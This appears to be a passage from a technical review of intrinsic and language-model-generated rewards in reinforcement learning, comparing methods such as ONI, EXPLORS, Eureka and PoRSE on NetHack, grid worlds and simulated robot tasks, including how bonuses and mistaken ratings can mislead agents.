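*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind in NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short text messages. The researchers' system, ONI, sends some of the messages to a language model, which labels each one as helpful or unhelpful for a goal. The agent earns a reward when it sees a helpful message. The researchers removed the game's own reward and gave one agent the goal of collecting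 gold without killing monsters, and another the goal of killing monsters without collecting gold. The first agent concentrated on gold and the second on combat.

They also tried a simpler method that compared the words in the messages with the words in the goal. It produced two agents that behaved almost identically, because the method ignores word order and their goals, "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold", use exactly the same words.

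Zheng and colleagues call ONI's output an intrinsic reward, which is also the usual name for a curiosity bonus. But ONI's output changes with the goal, so an agent can learn a chosen task from that reward alone. In this respect it is closer to a generated reward.

### When a wrong bonus does more than waste time

A poorly chosen bonus usually slows learning, while a wrong task reward trains the agent toward the wrong goal. If a count bonus sends the agent to an empty corner, the bonus shrinks with repeated visits and the task reward eventually outweighs it. An agent that trains only on a reward for standing in front of the door has no other reward to correct it.

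This holds only if the bonus fades. Suppose a language model rates every step the agent spends in front of the door as helpful, and each of those steps adds 0.05 to the task reward. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, standing there forever is worth 5 and opening the door is worth 1, so the best policy is never to open the door, even though the task reward is correct. An endless source of noise can also keep a prediction-error bonus from fading, and an episodic bonus resets every episode.

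A designer can make a mistaken rating temporary by fading it out. Triantafyllidis, Christianos and Li (2023), in *Intrinsic Language-Guided Exploration for Complex Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, train agents on

total reward = task reward + λ × w × rating

where the rating is a language model's score between 0 and 1 for an action, λ sets the scale, and the weight w falls in a straight line during training. If the 0.05 in the example fell to zero over 1,000 episodes, it would drop below the threshold of 0.01 after 800. From then on, opening the door at once would be the best policy again.

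Triantafyllidis and colleagues argue that wrong ratings will therefore not leave the agent with a bad policy. This is reasonable if the agent has enough training left to correct its habits and has found the task reward by then. But removing a bonus can also do harm. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's score collapsed when an RND bonus was faded out.

Whether a mistake is temporary therefore depends more on whether the reward lasts and whether the agent also trains on a correct task reward than on where the reward came from. For example, a language model's mistaken rating can fade harmlessly, while a curiosity bonus that lasts can permanently keep an agent from its goal.

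### Is reward generation a kind of shaping?

Researchers who generate rewards often describe the result as shaping. Ma and colleagues, who introduced Eureka, define the aim of reward design as producing a shaped version of a ground-truth reward that may be hard to optimise directly. Xie and colleagues subtitled Text2Reward "Reward Shaping with Language Models for Reinforcement Learning". Zheng and colleagues call the output of both methods intrinsic rewards.

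*Minding Motivation* (2025) uses "intrinsic motivation" more narrowly, for shaping rewards meant to work across many environments. Eureka's programs don't fit that description, because the language model writes each one for a particular task.

The numbers an agent receives do not settle the question. In the example program that rewards progress, the key and the door, the term for the door is the same as the sparse task reward. An agent trained on the whole program therefore gets exactly the same rewards as one trained on the sparse reward plus a generated bonus for progress and the key. More generally, anyone can write a generated reward as

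generated reward = task reward + (generated reward − task reward)

and call the part in brackets shaping.

With a curiosity bonus, the environment still supplies the reward for opening the door, so a language model that gets the goal wrong can only add a misleading bonus. A language model that generates the whole reward may leave out the reward for opening the door.

If shaping means adding to a task reward on which the agent also trains, the bonuses that Wang and colleagues generated for DoorKey are clearly shaping. Text2Reward's backflip is generation, because nobody had a reward for it. Eureka's benchmark tasks fall in between. They already had a measure of success that agents could train on directly, and *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024), which builds on Eureka, includes such agents as its "sparse reward" comparison. But Eureka's own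 agents don't train on that measure, which Eureka uses only to guide its search for a reward program.

A designer can also put a language model's advice into potential-based form, for example by giving a higher potential to states where the agent holds the key. With the usual correction at the end of an episode, bad advice could slow learning but could not change which policies are best for the task.

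### A learned reward with an exploration bonus

A program can also learn a shaping reward from the agent's own successes, without a language model. This works only after the agent has had some success, which is where an exploration bonus can help. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022), in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, combine the two in a method called EXPLORS:

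total reward = task reward + learned reward + count bonus

The program updates the learned reward by comparing the task return that followed each action with a critic's forecast. If the return after turning towards the key was 0.8 and the critic's forecast was 0.5, the program raises the learned reward for that turn relative to the other actions available at that point. The agent then gets immediate feedback for a choice whose benefit would otherwise appear many steps later. Before the agent has opened the door for the first time, the return and the forecast are both zero, so the learned reward doesn't change.

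Devidze and colleagues analyse a row of states in which the agent can step left or right. Stepping off the right-hand end earns 1, and stepping off either end finishes the episode. They prove how many steps a simplified learner needs to find the best policy with each reward. With 20 states to the right of the start and 40 to the left, their formulas give:

| Reward added to the task reward | Steps needed |
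|---|---|
| None | At least 524,288 on average |
| Learned reward | At least 524,288 on average |
| Count bonus | 1,240 |
| Both | At most 62 |

The learned reward is useless on its own because there are no successes to learn it from. The count bonus gets the agent to the goal but also keeps it exploring the other side of the row. With both, the agent can find the goal once and then concentrate on it.

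The first two figures reflect the simplified learner more than the difficulty of the task. An agent that tossed a coin at every step would first reach the goal after about 1,300 steps on average, because a wrong step sets it back by only one state. The theorem illustrates how the two rewards complement each other, but real agents are unlikely to gain as much.

The experiments used a similar row, a grid with four rooms, and a line on which the agent had to pick up the one correct key out of ten and carry it to a goal. Each task had a second version with a distractor, a place where the agent could get a reward of 0.01 without completing the task. Averaged over 20 or 30 runs, EXPLORS did better than either part alone on all of them.

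On the key task with the distractor, the learned reward alone did worse than no added reward. The agent found the small reward first, and the program then learned to reward the actions that led to it. The count bonus encouraged the agent to keep exploring. These tasks are all small, and Devidze and colleagues leave more complex environments to future work.

### A language model's judgements as the bonus

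The NetHack experiments that included a task reward show when a language model's judgement can be more useful than novelty. Three of the four tasks had sparse rewards. These were reaching a character called the Oracle, finding the staircase on the third level, and finding the staircase on the fourth. Agents trained on the task reward alone failed completely at all three, and Zheng and colleagues report that ONI did significantly better.

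Zheng and colleagues did not test ordinary curiosity bonuses because Klissarov and colleagues had already tried RND, NovelD and E3B on these tasks and found that none improved on using the task reward alone. Zheng and colleagues argue that NetHack is too large to explore exhaustively, so an agent rewarded equally for everything new will not find the task reward in a reasonable time. A language model has been trained on enough text to rate finding a hidden passage as probably useful.

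ONI's main technical problem is speed. The agent takes about 30,000 steps per second, far more than a language model can judge. Over 2 billion steps of training, the model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of what the agent saw. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways to extend these labels to the rest:

- **Look-up:** The program stores each label in a table. A message earns a reward if the table lists it as helpful, and nothing if it has no label yet.
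- **Classification:** A small network learns to predict the labels, so that it can also judge messages the language model has not seen.
- **Ranking:** The language model compares pairs of messages, and a network learns a score that agrees with its choices.

Look-up did almost as well as classification, probably because many messages repeat early in the game. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, look-up did much worse, while classification did about as well as before. Ranking can distinguish a few gold pieces from hundreds, but it brought no clear gain.

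Classification also matched an earlier system, Motif, on every task except the Oracle. Motif needs messages collected from an agent that has already trained for a billion steps on the game's score, so it benefits from a frequent reward that the designer of a sparse-reward task may not have.

ONI's reward also has an episodic part, so it still depends partly on novelty. The word-comparison method did well with an episodic part but failed completely on the same tasks without one. The Oracle results also need caution, because agents in earlier work found ways to earn that reward without doing what the designers intended.

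Triantafyllidis and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate actions instead of messages. In their first test, an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and can move straight down or diagonally down to the right. It reaches the goal in the bottom right corner only if every move is diagonal. The ratings helped on grids of up to 192 × 192 squares, where a random agent would essentially never succeed. But the prompt included the positions of the agent and the goal, so rating the actions only required working out that diagonal moves lead to the goal.

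In the second, harder test, a simulated robot arm had to combine up to seven skills in the right order to take a vial from a drawer, put it in a rack and move it onto a conveyor belt. An agent with the fading ratings did much better than agents with count, ICM or RND bonuses. An agent that simply took the action GPT-4 rated highest did badly, so the ratings were useful for exploration but not reliable enough to follow directly. Adding the ratings to the other bonuses also improved results.

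In *Exploring Beyond Curiosity Rewards*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) use a language model to make curiosity more selective. Their method, iLLM, describes to the model what the agent has seen and done, and prompts it to suggest actions and compress the history. iLLM can also translate states and actions directly into the model's internal representation of words, which reduces the need for text descriptions. They report that agents needed less experience to learn than with earlier curiosity methods on Atari games and three other sets of tasks.

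### Adding a bonus to a generated reward

A generated reward can leave an agent stuck if it describes the goal but doesn't guide the agent toward it. In *Master Skill Learning with Policy-Grounded Synergy of LLM-based Reward Shaping and Exploring*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2026) address this with a system called PoRSE. A language model writes a reward for the goal, as in Eureka, and also lists the state features that matter for the task. The system bases its exploration bonus on those features alone. In a grid with ten irrelevant lamps, a good list would include the key and the door but not the lamps, so the agent would earn no bonus for switching them.

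PoRSE then searches for a good combination by trying different weights for the two rewards and using the results of training to revise both. To avoid training every agent from scratch, it starts each new agent with network weights that blend those of the best agent so far with random ones.

The most striking results come from two tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands, opening a door inward and a throwing and catching task called TwoCatch:

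| Reward | Door | TwoCatch |
|---|---|---|
| Generated goal reward only (Eureka) | 0% | 0% |
| Exploration bonus only | 0% | 0% |
| Both (PoRSE) | 97% | 25% |

These figures are success rates, and PoRSE's come from the best of five settings for the balance between the two rewards. Chang and colleagues report that PoRSE clearly outperformed the other methods on 23 of 24 robot tasks.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of combining the rewards, because Eureka trains each agent from scratch and PoRSE does not. Removing the blending of old and new weights cut the result on TwoCatch by 95%, which would reduce a 25% success rate to about 1%. Reusing earlier training was therefore at least as important there as having both rewards. The effect of the rewards is clearer for Anymal, a four-legged robot, whose score fell sharply without either one.

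The features chosen by the language model also explain only part of PoRSE's advantage. When Chang and colleagues replaced them with randomly assembled, invalid features, PoRSE did worse but still beat all the other methods on three tasks.

Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar combination in DoorKey. The agent received the sparse task reward, a novelty bonus, and a language model's rating from 0 to 10 of whether the objects in view would help it. They ran the agent three times with the novelty bonus alone and three times with both the bonus and the rating.

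The combined runs had an average reward between 0.3 and 0.4, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for novelty alone. But two of the combined runs learned the task and one barely did, while novelty alone produced the best single run, one moderate run and one complete failure. Quadros and colleagues conclude that the combination learns faster and more reliably, but three runs of each are too few to establish that.

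A curiosity bonus can also interfere with a generated reward that already guides the agent well. The closest evidence comes from the invisible-path task of Malegaonkar and colleagues, where adding E3B to a hand-written progress reward made most agents less successful, while NovelD interfered less.
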